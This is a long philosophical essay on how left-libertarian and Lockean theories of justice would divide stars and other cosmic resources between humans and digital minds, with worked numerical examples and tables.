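The difficulty is greater with digital minds, because nobody knows how many there will be. If ten trillion of them shared the stars equally with humans, everyone would still get about 100 million stars, even on the lowest estimate of the number of stars. With 10²⁴ digital minds, there would be less than one star each even on the highest estimate. The owners would have to know roughly how many digital minds there will be before they took anything.

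Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, describes three versions of the proviso that avoid counting people. They compare what one generation leaves with an amount of resources:

- A generation must leave at least the equivalent of what the first, prehistoric generation took for itself. This asks very little in space, because prehistoric people took no stars.
- It must leave what the next generation would have inherited if no earlier generation had made the world better or worse. The first digital minds would get the equivalent of all the stars, untouched.
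- It must leave what the next generation would have inherited if the present generation alone had made no difference. The first digital minds would do at least as well as under the previous version, but later ones might not. If the present owners burned half the stars, the generation after them would only have to pass on the other half.

Gosseries also thinks a Lockean has no particular reason to compensate later people for the cold of a minor ice age, because nobody caused it. Steiner and Vallentyne disagree. They imagine two people whose lives don't overlap, a slowly cooling climate, and 100 units of oil, which would exactly make up for the colder conditions the second person will face. Gosseries's Lockean would let the first person burn 50 units, but Steiner and Vallentyne would require that person to leave all 100, because they care about the value of everything nature gives each person.

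The expansion of the universe causes a natural loss of this kind. By Ord's figures, a mind that starts up 50 million years from now will have about 1 per cent fewer galaxies within reach. On Gosseries's Lockean view, earlier claimants owe it nothing for the missing galaxies, while Steiner and Vallentyne would require them to leave it more of those that remain. This requirement is persuasive if everyone has an equal claim to the value of nature, but someone who thinks that claimants need only avoid doing harm has little reason to accept it.

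They also disagree with Gosseries's tentative suggestion that shares belong to whole generations. Suppose ten people live first and twenty live later. Equal shares for each generation would let the first ten use up half of all natural resources, while equal shares for each person would let them use up only a third. Individual shares suit digital minds better, since minds that start up every few seconds don't form generations.

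### Titles that stay conditional

Steiner and Vallentyne avoid having to predict how many latecomers there will be. They say in a note that, strictly speaking, no proviso on acquisition is needed, because all ownership of natural resources, however acquired, depends on continuing to satisfy a proviso. Nozick's "historical shadow" similarly makes titles conditional, but Steiner and Vallentyne's condition requires equal shares.

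In their example, natural resources are worth 90 units and there are ten people. Each may own up to 9 units, as long as nobody degrades them. Then twenty more people come into existence. The fair share falls to 90/30, or 3 units, and anyone who holds more must give up the excess or pay for it. In general, if resources worth *V* belong to *n* people and *m* more arrive, the share falls from *V*/*n* to *V*/(*n* + *m*).

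On this view, the ten billion humans did nothing wrong by claiming every star, but the first digital mind can still demand a share. This doesn't require ascribing rights to beings that don't exist yet, because the digital mind's claim begins only when it comes into existence. Even people who think that only existing beings who can make choices have rights can accept this, since the digital mind is now such a being. The owners can't justify keeping everything now by pointing out that it didn't exist when they claimed the stars.

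The owners must still be careful about what they use up. Collecting a star's light takes nothing from a mind that starts up later, because the light would have escaped anyway, but dismantling the star for fuel leaves less for that mind. Steiner and Vallentyne limit the use of resources as well as their ownership, because otherwise someone could lay waste to natural resources on a huge scale without committing an injustice, as long as they never claimed to own them. People who have used up their own shares cannot ask for a new division, because the right is only to an initial share.

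Some stars might become unowned again when their owners die. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the dead have no rights and therefore can't leave property to anyone, so whatever people still own at death returns to the common pool. Owners can get round this by giving things away while alive, on terms that take effect when they die. A company may also last indefinitely, in which case a galaxy it owns might never return to the pool.

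One objection is that conditional titles are insecure. Someone planning a million-year project wants to know she will keep the star, but her fair share shrinks whenever another claimant appears. She can keep it by paying compensation, however, and latecomers have a claim only to the value of the star itself, not to what she has built there. Steiner and Vallentyne would also charge whoever deliberately created the new claimant before charging anyone else.

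### Minds that exist because of the taking

The non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raises a different objection. As Wolf explains it, a large-scale policy changes who meets whom and which children are born, so eventually everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it. Even if the policy leaves these people a poorer world, it has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived.

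A digital mind's existence can depend much more directly on someone's claim to a resource. Suppose a woman claims a star, surrounds it with computers, and starts up a mind called M to manage them. M has a good life but owns nothing. When M asks for a share of the star, she replies that if she had left the star alone, there would have been no computers and no M, so claiming it has not made M worse off.

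Some latecomers are not in M's position. If the same program with the same starting data counts as the same mind, then a mind whose designers had stored a copy before the stars were claimed might have run somewhere even without the claims. The claims can therefore make that mind worse off. This means the problem may affect software less than it affects human children, whose identity philosophers usually tie to a particular conception.

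In M's case, the objection defeats every reading of the proviso that depends on how M would have fared if no one had taken the star. Nozick compares M's position with one in which the star stays in common use, but M doesn't exist in that world. The strict reading also fails, because M could have taken nothing there. Gosseries's versions avoid the objection if they only compare amounts of resources, but not if they entitle M in particular to at least what it would otherwise have had.

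Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, uses an unusual baseline, the closest possible world in which the person who took the resource never existed. If a neighbour of the star's owner made the digital mind M, M would probably still exist in that world and be free to use the star. But if the owner made M, M would not exist there. An owner would then owe something to other people's creations and nothing to her own, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

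Readings that require an equal or sufficient share can still apply to M, because M can have too little however it came to exist. But Steiner and Vallentyne's Egalitarian Proviso forbids a taking only if it "adversely affects" somebody who ends up with less than an equal share of the opportunities to use resources. If taking the star brought M into existence, the taking did not adversely affect M, so the owner satisfies the proviso even though M has nothing.

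Steiner and Vallentyne set the non-identity problem aside, but their idea that ownership stays conditional answers it. The problem concerns acts that determine who will exist. Once M exists, the owner's choice between keeping the whole star and sharing it is not such an act. M exists either way and is worse off if the owner keeps everything. The same reply would work for Nozick's proviso if he compared M's present position with what it would be if the owner released the star today, though M might then gain very little, because it would have to compete with everyone else for the light.

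Wolf has a different reply, which is that we owe many duties to people because of their roles. A teacher has obligations to her students whoever they turn out to be, and someone who rolls a boulder down a mountain wrongs whoever is on the path. But unlike a hiker hit by the boulder, M would not have been better off if the act had never happened. Wolf's reply therefore works only if it is possible to wrong somebody without making them worse off. Feinberg's example of the bomber suggests that it is. Wolf notes that one could change the story so that the children would not have existed if the man hadn't planted the bomb, and he would surely still wrong them. Nozick's remarks about parents who have a child to get a slave also suggest this. But these cases involve killing and slavery, and it is much less obvious that giving M no share of a star wrongs it.

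### One-eighth of the Solar System

Owners who want to leave something for latecomers could put part of space off limits. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness.

The one-eighth limit is meant to leave time to stop before everything is in use. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, use doubles about every 20 years (ln 2 / ln 1.035). Use that starts at one-eighth reaches a quarter after about 20 years, a half after 40 and everything after 60. The table shows how this time changes with the growth rate.

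| Annual growth | Doubling time | From one-eighth to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 60 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 42 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 22 years |

The growth rate of 3.5 per cent comes from the history of iron. The world made about half a million tons of pig iron in 1800 and half a billion tons of steel in 1994, a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings in 194 years. Elvis and Milligan considered a lower limit, such as 1/16 or 1/32, but that would mean projecting growth further ahead, where a small error in the rate matters more. Over a century, growth of 3 per cent multiplies use by 19, and growth of 3.5 per cent multiplies it by 31.

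One-eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's known reserves. But a millionfold increase takes only about 20 doublings, so an industry that began at the scale of today's iron mining and grew at 3.5 per cent a year would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years. The icy bodies beyond Neptune would add only about 60 years to the time before everything ran out, and the distant comets of the Oort cloud another 80.

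The limit covers the Solar System as a whole, so restraint in one place can offset heavy mining in another. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons, and by mass in the asteroid belt. A tonne taken from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count as two towards the limit, to discourage mining there.

Digital minds could not settle in the seven-eighths that Elvis and Milligan would leave as wilderness, any more than humans could. Elvis and Milligan adopt the idea of the US Wilderness Act of 1964 that in a wilderness "man himself is a visitor who does not remain". They want to protect future people from a sudden shortage, and if latecomers could take whatever they needed from the wilderness, there would be no time left to stop before one. Other supporters of wilderness in space would have a different reason to refuse latecomers. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness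 or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes conservationists who believe that people have obligations to planets and moons themselves.

Digital minds could also make the warning period far too short. Elvis and Milligan mention that settlers released two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, and that within six years there were 22 million, a doubling every 3.6 months. If demand for materials grew that fast, it would go from one-eighth of the Solar System to all of it in 11 months.

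Settlement between the stars would grow very differently, because nothing travels faster than light. A settled region can grow at most like a sphere whose radius increases at a steady rate, so its volume grows with the cube of time. A sphere with half the radius has one-eighth of the volume. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, settlers who took a million years to fill one-eighth of a region would therefore need another million to fill the rest. That is ample warning, although an order to stop would take a long time to catch up with settlers travelling at nearly the speed of light.

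### The cost of waiting

Schmidtz argues that leaving things unowned is often a poor way to save them: "The commons is not a time capsule." On some reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, people catch fish by pouring bleach into the water or setting off explosives, which also kills the coral. A fisherman who holds back leaves the reef to the next person with dynamite. He can save it for his children only if someone has the right to keep others out. Schmidtz therefore argues that when a resource is scarce, the proviso may require people to appropriate it.

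An asteroid is unlike a reef because its metal will still be there in a billion years if nobody touches it. If somebody starts to strip the asteroids, Schmidtz's argument shows that a reserve needs a guard, but not that the guard should own it for private use. He notes that the US National Park Service claims a right to exclude people. His argument is compatible with the one-eighth limit if somebody enforces the limit.

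Schmidtz also thinks latecomers gain more from appropriation than the first takers do. The English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 lived much shorter lives than the poorest Americans do now, and he says if anybody deserved compensation, it would be the first takers. This is a serious argument against pitying latecomers merely for being late. But later Americans benefited largely because they could inherit property, earn wages and buy things. If digital minds are cheap to copy, competition among them might push their wages down to the cost of their electricity, and most of the gains would go to those who own the stars. Wolf doubts that markets reliably provide for future people, because it can be rational for owners to use up a resource and leave later generations much worse off.

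Spafford objects that conservation doesn't benefit everyone. Enclosing a pond may prevent overfishing, but someone who wants fish only this week would do better if the pond stayed open. Similarly, a digital mind that expects to run for a week would gain nothing from an owner who preserves a star for a billion years.

The race to claim resources in space could destroy them. The economist Robin Hanson called this "burning the cosmic commons". Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains that if people may keep whatever they can grab and defend, they have a reason to waste resources on faster probes just to arrive before their rivals. It adds that nobody knows how large the waste would be. In the worst case, the race could use up much of the value of space and favour those with "locust" values, who want only to acquire and consume.

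Such a race would be wasteful. A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This is about 6.1 *mc*² at 99 per cent of the speed of light and about 21.4 *mc*² at 99.9 per cent. On a journey of a million light years, the faster probe needs three and a half times as much energy and arrives about 9,000 years sooner. Arriving first could win its owner a galaxy, but for everyone else it mainly changes who owns that galaxy.

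Friedman's worry about the Homestead Act applies here on a much larger scale. Letting the first taker keep everything encourages a race to claim resources, and so does an unguarded reserve. Conditional ownership reduces the incentive to race because those who come first must later share what they claim, but this works only if somebody can make them share. Forethought suggests putting a superintelligent AI on every probe to enforce property rights and limits on racing, since a distant government would learn of violations far too late. People might have to delay the first launches until they had agreed on the rules. Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code.

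The loss from the delay itself would be small by comparison. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, waiting 460 years would put about 1,400 galaxies out of reach, or one in 14 million of those now reachable. A latecomer whose share shrinks by that fraction has very little to complain about, though someone who wants as many good lives as possible may consider the loss terrible.

A permanent reserve would waste much more starlight than a delay would. Leaving seven-eighths of the stars unused would waste their light for as long as the reserve lasted. Locke's ban on waste is a reason against such a reserve. Conditional ownership would let the present owners use the light until someone else had a claim to it.

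### Paying instead of reserving

Owners could also compensate latecomers instead of setting stars aside for them. Steiner and Vallentyne allow people to use more than their share of natural resources if they leave something else of equal value, such as improved land or factories. In their example with 90 units, someone who holds 9 units when the fair share falls to 3 could keep all 9 by handing over machines worth 6 units.

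Steiner and Vallentyne speculate that although people today use more than their share of natural resources, they leave future people enough knowledge and technology to make up for it on average. They also see no duty to make sacrifices for later people who will have better opportunities. The owners of the stars could say the same to a new digital mind, which starts life with all the science they have left. But Steiner and Vallentyne count what people leave for others to use. A new mind can freely use published science but not someone else's computer, so the owners can't count their own machines as compensation.

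The form of the compensation matters as well as its value. On Layman's reading, Locke wanted people to be free from arbitrary power as well as to have food and shelter, which is why he objected even to a kind absolute monarch. If a star's owner can cut off a digital mind's electricity at will, the mind is in much the same position as that monarch's subjects, however generous its allowance. Layman's Locke would require everyone to accept a common civil authority, which need not undo the owners' titles. Without such an authority, the compensation should include hardware that the mind owns and an energy supply that no single owner can shut off. A mind might reasonably prefer one small star on those terms to a much larger allowance that depends on an owner's goodwill.

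## Humans and digital minds divide space into equal shares

Suppose a fixed number of humans and digital minds meet to divide the stars before anyone has claimed one. They agree that none of them made the stars and that everyone should get an equal share. They can still disagree about what has to be equal, as left-libertarians do. Some left-libertarians want everyone to hold resources of equal value, while others want everyone to have an equally good opportunity to live well. If most of the claimants are super-beneficiaries, which need far fewer resources than humans to live well, equal value leaves humans with a small part of the stars, but equal opportunity can give humans nearly all of them.

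### Equal value

The American reformer Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) for a "single tax" on the rent of land. Vallentyne states the rule behind this tax in general form, as a requirement that people who hold more than an equal share per person pay the others the competitive value of the excess, which is the price it would fetch at auction or in a market where supply equals demand.

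Steiner (2011), in *The Global Fund*, applies this idea to the whole world. The owners of each site pay a tax of 100 per cent on its unimproved value:

*tax on a site = gross market value − value of the improvements*

Each of the *n* claimants then receives an equal share, *T*/*n*, of the total tax revenue *T*. Someone who owes *t* on their own sites therefore pays *t* − *T*/*n* overall, and claimants who hold little receive more than they owe. Suppose a star with solar collectors around it would sell for 150 million dollars, and the collectors account for 50 million of that. Its owner owes 100 million. The owner of an identical star with nothing built around it also owes 100 million, so the tax doesn't penalise building, and it makes hoarding idle stars expensive.

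Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, singles out natural resources because nothing comes from nothing. Every made thing has natural resources somewhere in its history, so nobody's title to it can be better than the titles to those resources. A revised version, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, adds that whoever appropriates a resource takes away a freedom that everyone else had. Payment for the resource compensates them for this loss, so they can claim it whether or not they are poor. Steiner prefers a single grant of capital to a regular income because it lets people decide when to spend the money and how much risk to take. A digital mind that expects to run for only a week would probably also prefer the single grant.

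Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne’s Response to Jan Narveson*, accepts that left-libertarian rights are compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference, but thinks radical right-libertarian rights are too. He therefore doubts that an appeal to freedom can decide between them. If he is correct, Steiner needs another reason to make the payments equal, such as the fact that no claimant made the stars.

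Steiner also counts part of people's abilities as natural resources. Children inherit genetic information that goes back to creatures who were not persons, so nobody made it. Parents would pay a tax on its value, which would in effect transfer money to parents whose children had less favourable genes. He excludes what upbringing and training contribute, because that results from people's choices. But engineers choose most of what makes a digital mind efficient, so by the same reasoning its makers would owe little or nothing, unless they had copied a human brain. Human parents would pay into the fund and digital minds would draw equal shares from it, so a tax meant to offset bad genetic luck would move wealth from humans to minds that get more out of the same resources.

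### Equal opportunity

Vallentyne objects that shares of equal value can leave some people with very good prospects and others with very bad ones, because such shares do nothing for those who begin life with a disability. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, proposes a stronger rule, under which someone may acquire unowned resources if and only if everyone else can still acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous when they let each person reach the same level of welfare.

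This rule is simple if each claimant gets a constant amount of welfare, *w*, from every unit of resources. A claimant who holds *r* units then gets *w* × *r* in welfare. The shares are equally advantageous when this product is the same number, *L*, for everyone, so each claimant's share is *r* = *L*/*w*. A claimant who gets half as much welfare from each unit receives twice as many units.

Otsuka wants to equalise opportunities, not results. He imagines two equally capable people who start with equal shares. One works hard and invests, while the other lies on a beach and uses up his share. After a year the first is much richer, but the second could have made the same choices and has no claim to the difference. *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson 1989) had already defended this standard as an account of what egalitarians should care about. But *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*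 (Arneson 2010) argues against combining self-ownership with such a demanding form of equality, as Otsuka does.

Otsuka answers the worry about self-ownership with an analogy. If a government gives more of its own land to people who inherited little than to people who inherited a lot, it takes nothing from anybody's inheritance. Likewise, a rule that lets less talented people acquire more land doesn't take anyone's talents. Granting a healthy person a smaller field doesn't violate self-ownership the way forcing them to give up a kidney would.

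Otsuka also describes an island where disabled people own all the beaches and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers pay for access to the sea with food, so nobody has to force them to help. Humans who could no longer compete with digital minds might similarly live by renting out their stars. But he acknowledges that if the able-bodied wanted only enough to live on, they would have no reason to trade, however much the disabled owned. Digital minds that were content with their own stars would likewise have no reason to rent any from humans.

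Vallentyne combines Otsuka's standard with George's method of payment. People may take more than their equal-opportunity share if they pay for the excess. If the share is *s* units and the competitive price is *p* per unit, someone who holds *r* units owes *p* × (*r* − *s*) to those who have less than an equal opportunity. Anyone who holds no more than *s* owes nothing, even if others are badly off, and those who do owe need only promote equality as far as their payment efficiently can. In *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, Vallentyne also rules out levelling down, which means making some people worse off without making anyone better off.

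### A thousand units

Suppose 10 humans and 90 digital minds share 1,000 identical units of resources. A human gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit, and a digital mind gets 100. Under an equal division, everyone receives 10 units of resources.

If each human gets *x* units, each digital mind needs only *x*/100 for equal welfare, so 10*x* + 90*x*/100 = 1,000, or 10.9*x* = 1,000, and *x* is about 91.7. The table compares both rules with the utilitarian aim of maximizing total welfare.

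| Rule | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets | Humans' part of the whole | Welfare of each human | Welfare of each digital mind | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 90,100 |
| Equal welfare | 91.7 | 0.92 | 92% | 91.7 | 91.7 | 9,174 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 11.1 | 0% | 0 | 1,111 | 100,000 |

Leaving aside Steiner's tax on genes, George's rule and Steiner's tax both give the first row. The units are identical, so shares of equal value contain equal numbers of units. Otsuka's rule gives the second row. Vallentyne's does too, but the digital minds could keep more units by paying for them. If each digital mind held 10 units, it would owe the price of about 9.1 units, and the 90 minds together would owe the humans the price of 817 units.

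In the last row, the total stays the same however the digital minds divide the 1,000 units among themselves. The table shows an equal split, but one mind could hold all of them. Giving one unit to a human would lower total welfare by 99.

### Why the more efficient get less

Otsuka's rule compensates people who are bad at turning resources into welfare. He had human disabilities in mind, but every human is disabled in this sense compared with a super-beneficiary, a digital mind that needs very few resources to reach any given level of welfare. The rule therefore gives such minds very small shares.

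The next table keeps the same 100 claimants and changes only the digital minds' efficiency.

| Welfare a digital mind gets per unit | Units for each digital mind | Humans' part of the whole | Welfare of every claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 52.6 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 92% | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 99% | 99.1 |

As the digital minds become more efficient, their share shrinks but their welfare rises. A mind that gets 100 units of welfare from each unit of resources has about nine times the welfare it would have if it were only as efficient as a human. The small share is much easier to defend because Otsuka's rule lets the digital minds gain from their efficiency, provided that everyone else gains as much.

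The left-libertarians Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka offer another defence in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*. They grant that talented people might deserve more of what they help to produce, but find it much less plausible that talent entitles anyone to more than an equal share of resources that nobody produced. This argument also applies to a talent for enjoying starlight. It is a good reason not to give super-beneficiaries more than others, but it doesn't show that they should get less.

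In the review essay *Left-Libertarianism*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004) objects to a related proposal, under which society would charge talented people more for the same resources because they get more out of them. She calls this price discrimination and says it strains the idea of equal shares. Her objection also applies to Vallentyne's rule, under which a digital mind with 10 units would have to pay for most of them, while a human with 10 units would receive money. Otsuka can reply that he promised equally advantageous shares, not equal amounts. But the digital minds may ask why advantage should be measured by welfare alone. They might want resources for scientific work or for a monument that outlasts them, and 0.92 units would be too little for a large monument.

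A mind with such plans would have a reason to make itself less efficient. If one of the 90 rewrote its code so that it got only as much welfare from a unit as a human does, Otsuka's formula would raise its share from 0.92 units to about 84. Its welfare would fall slightly, from 91.7 to 84, but it would control far more of the universe. Vallentyne can deny it the larger share because he holds people responsible for losses they knowingly cause. Otsuka can deny it too, since the mind had an equal opportunity and gave it up.

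The rule looks worst when a claimant, through no choice of its own, gets very little welfare from resources. The Mises Review stresses that Otsuka's standard must include everyone, especially the disabled. Suppose one of the ten humans is so severely depressed that he gets only a thousandth of a unit of welfare from each unit of resources. To equalise welfare, he must receive about 990 of the 1,000 units, which leaves all 100 claimants with a welfare of about 0.99. The other 99 lose almost everything to make one man slightly less miserable.

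Under utilitarianism, Nozick's utility monster gets everything because it gains so much welfare from each unit of resources, while under strict equality of welfare the depressed man gets almost everything because he gains so little. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism because of the monster should be equally uneasy about strict equality of welfare. Dividing resources equally avoids both results because shares don't depend on how efficiently someone turns resources into welfare, but it gives the depressed man nothing extra.

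Vallentyne's ban on levelling down doesn't apply here, because the man gains a little from every unit. Vallentyne also says that justice never requires people to promote equality as far as possible, and that prosperity matters too. This could allow a limit on what the others must give up, but he doesn't say what the limit would be. His rule still requires them to pay for everything above their equal-opportunity shares.

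The case against equal welfare is weaker if there is a limit to how much humans can benefit from resources. Suppose no human can get more than 50 units of welfare, however much they own. Ten humans can then use only 500 units of resources. Holding the digital minds to the same level of welfare would require only 45 more and leave 455 unused, which would be levelling down. Vallentyne's view lets the digital minds use the rest, so humans would hold half the resources instead of 92 per cent, and each digital mind would have a welfare of about 556. If a human could use only one unit of resources, humans would need 1 per cent. A limit seems realistic in space, since it is hard to see how a person would benefit from a second galaxy.

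Otsuka's result therefore does not by itself show that the rule is absurd, because it is reasonable to give a small share to someone who lives as well on it as everyone else does on theirs. The rule becomes hard to accept when it requires large sacrifices for tiny gains, and the case of the depressed man shows that this can happen without digital minds. A limit on such sacrifices would keep most of the rule's appeal but give up strict equality of opportunity.

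Claimants would still have to find out how efficiently everyone turns resources into welfare. *Libertarianism without inequality* (Crooked Timber, 2003) objects that a taker can't apply Otsuka's comparative standard without knowing a great deal about everyone else, and that an absolute standard would require much less knowledge. The difficulty is severe with digital minds because nobody knows how to compare their welfare with a human's, and an error can greatly change the division. If the digital minds in the example got 10 units of welfare from each unit of resources instead of 100, the humans' share would fall from 92 to 53 per cent. Each side would also have a reason to understate how much welfare it gets from resources, since that would increase its share.

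### Fried's charge of indeterminacy

A left-libertarian might defend giving humans either 10 per cent of the stars or 92 per cent. For this kind of reason, Fried suspects that left-libertarians share little except a name. She thinks their two principles, self-ownership and equal claims to nature, are too vague to yield definite rights.

Her argument about self-ownership comes from the Legal Realists, American lawyers of the early twentieth century who broke ownership down into separate powers. One person can own an estate while others have the right to live on it, farm it, mine it or cross it. Each of these rights also limits what everyone else may do. Saying only that people own themselves therefore doesn't settle whether someone may blow smoke in another person's face, or how much waste heat a digital mind in space may send towards its neighbour's hardware.

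Vallentyne and colleagues accept that ownership is a bundle of rights, but they deny that its contents are arbitrary. They define full self-ownership as the strongest set of rights people can have over themselves that lets somebody else have the same rights over everything else. This definition determines who may use what. The owner of a hammer may use it without asking anyone, but needs the car owner's consent to smash a car with it, because that also uses the car. They admit that the definition leaves open how much compensation a victim can claim and how far people may go in enforcing their rights.

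They also concede that self-ownership, strictly understood, forbids putting out a dangerous fire if doing so sends up a chip of stone that lightly hits a stranger's hand. They prefer a looser version that may allow such things when the risk is very small, the harm is trivial or impossible to foresee, or the benefits are enormous. Under the strict version, one digital mind could not warm another's processor by a thousandth of a degree without permission. Under the looser version, somebody has to decide how much warming is trivial. Self-ownership clearly forbids wiping a mind's memory, but Fried is right that it gives little guidance about waste heat.

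Fried also finds no agreement about what counts as a natural resource. George meant land. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would consider dividing all external means that help people pursue a good life, whether or not somebody made them. If humans and digital minds shared only the stars, the digital minds could keep whatever technology they had invented, but on Van Parijs's broad view they might have to share that technology too. Fried adds that once talent and the willingness to work also count as resources to be divided, self-ownership protects almost nothing.

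She also thinks many left-libertarians are inconsistent, because they justify taxing resources by saying the earth belongs to everyone equally, but then spend the money on people with fewer talents. She asks why people should receive extra for lacking talent if talented people owe nothing extra for having it. She suspects the real motive is ordinary egalitarianism, which would require no theory about land or stars.

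Vallentyne and colleagues reply that they never meant to derive equality from self-ownership. They hold the two principles separately because agents, unlike natural resources, direct their own lives. Steiner can compensate people for differences in talent out of the value of genes, while others rely openly on a sense of fairness and are "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians". They also think their view adds to ordinary egalitarianism, because left-libertarians first ask who may take the resources that production needs, while John Rawls and his followers ask how people who cooperate should divide what they produce. The left-libertarian answer applies to everyone in the world, not only to the members of one society.

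That difference matters a great deal in space because humans and digital minds in distant galaxies might never trade or share a government. A principle for dividing the benefits of cooperation would then not apply to them, even though they could still compete for the same unclaimed star.

Fried (2005) stands by both charges in *Left-libertarianism, once more*. A related complaint, made on Crooked Timber, is that Otsuka's attempt to reconcile equality with self-ownership seems to give egalitarians nearly everything they want and libertarians almost nothing. That isn't quite fair, because on Otsuka's view nobody may force a digital mind to work or harvest parts of it, however much others would gain.

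The joint reply shows that each version of left-libertarianism can give definite answers, but not which version the claimants should adopt. That choice matters less among humans, whose capacities for welfare probably don't differ a hundredfold. Once some claimants are super-beneficiaries, it determines who gets most of the universe.

### Pricing a star

Steiner's tax and Vallentyne's payments both require a price, but stars have none because nobody sells them. Political theorists have written much less about resources beyond national borders than about those inside them, and *Resources Outside of the State* describes that debate as still "relatively embryonic".

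Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, proposes to find prices with an imaginary auction, adapted from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In this scenario, aliens drive humanity off the Earth, and a few survivors from each nation are stranded on a small planet with plenty of resources. Brown gives each person, rather than each nation, the same number of clamshells to bid with. The auctioneer divides the planet into lots, changes them on request, and repeats the sale until nobody prefers somebody else's bundle.

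An auction of this kind shows why a division into shares of equal value doesn't take efficiency into account. Clamshells are good only for bidding, so bids depend on how much a bidder wants one lot compared with another. A digital mind that benefits 100 times as much as a human from every lot makes the same bids as a human with the same preferences.

When the lots differ, shares of equal value can contain different numbers of lots. Suppose the thousand lots are 50 planets that humans could live on and 950 bare stars, and each of the 100 claimants has 100 clamshells. If the 10 humans want only planets and the 90 digital minds want only stars, the planets sell for 20 clamshells each and the stars for about 9.5. Each human gets 5 planets and each digital mind gets between 10 and 11 stars. Humans then hold 5 per cent of the lots but 10 per cent of the value, and no claimant would want to swap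 shares with another.

Brown sets out three tests for any pricing method. It must not depend on an arbitrary earlier distribution, everyone must be able to reasonably accept it, and it must not discriminate unfairly.

Prices can be arbitrary because what people want depends partly on what they expect to own. A digital mind that expects a large share may plan a project that needs a whole galaxy, which then raises the price of galaxies. Brown answers that bidders can base their plans on honest estimates of an equal share and revise them each time the auctioneer repeats the sale. This circularity does much less harm if everybody starts with the same number of clamshells than it would if the prices came from a real market in which a few companies already owned most of the stars.

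A method of division is unacceptable if some claimants have good reason to feel alienated by it. Someone who holds the Moon sacred may not want to bid for it, but refusing would leave it to whoever wanted to mine it. A method could also discriminate against either humans or digital minds. Humans couldn't take part in an auction with millisecond rounds, and an auction that valued planets only by how comfortable they were for humans would misprice nearly everything that digital minds want.

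Even a fair auction has a further problem, because buyers usually pay less for benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 10,000 years away is worth less than one part in 10⁴³ of the same benefit today. A company could therefore pay almost nothing now to own a star that takes 10,000 years to reach. Equal shares of today's market value could then be extremely unequal shares of what people will eventually have.

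Charging rent only once the star comes into use would avoid this, because the holder would pay nothing during the journey and the full competitive rent afterwards. But if holders had to hand over the entire rent, nobody would pay to own a bare star, so sale prices would no longer reflect what stars were worth. The fund would have to keep auctioning leases to find out. The fund also couldn't charge twice for the same value, since, as Steiner notes, a separate tax on using natural resources would reduce what the tax on owning them brings in.

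Collecting the rent may be harder than setting it. No single fund could serve the whole accessible universe, because the most distant settlers could never send anything back. Claimants across such distances would have to divide the stars themselves at the start, or accept many local funds that would not make up for differences between regions.

### Who creates the value

Some right-libertarians deny that there is any unearned value to share. According to Vallentyne, the economist Israel Kirzner argued in 1978 that people who discover a resource in effect create it and are therefore entitled to it. On this view, a prospector who finds platinum in an asteroid owes nobody a share, because nobody could use the platinum until the prospector found it.

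Vallentyne thinks the argument fails but doesn't say why. One problem is that a discovery only provides knowledge of the metal, which would have existed anyway. By Nozick's reasoning about discoveries, a prospector who finds the metal a year before the next one would have may deserve a generous reward for that year, but hardly permanent ownership. The argument is even weaker for stars, because anyone can see them, and the first company to reach one will seldom have discovered it.

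*Justice, Attachment and Natural Resources* makes the more moderate argument that someone who adds value to a resource has a plausible claim to at least part of that value, even if nobody made the resource. Steiner can agree, since his tax excludes the value of improvements.

Credit for the price of an untouched star is harder to assign. Brown gives the example of silicon, whose price depends on methods of purifying it and on demand for computer chips and solar panels. People haven't contributed equally to those technologies, so some might claim more than an equal share of silicon's value. Similarly, a star would be worth very little if nobody could build collectors or had a use for so much power. If digital minds had invented the collectors and were the main buyers of power, they could claim to have created nearly all the value that humans wanted a share of.

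Brown's limited reply is that people who never invented anything may still have contributed by buying products that depend on the technology, and that those who could not contribute at all may simply have had bad luck. The humans in this case could add that the digital minds' inventions rest on centuries of human science. Fried accepts that almost nothing people sell would have value without the rest of society, but points out that this reasoning "has no logical stopping point". If humans may claim the digital minds' inventions because those inventions depend on human science, it is hard to say what the digital minds could keep.

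The better reply is that the humans' claim doesn't depend on having created the value. A digital mind that invents a collector can own it and charge others for the design, but it did not make the star, and claiming the star stops everyone else from using it. The mind's demand helps set the price, but wanting a star doesn't make the mind its owner, since humans and other digital minds want stars too.

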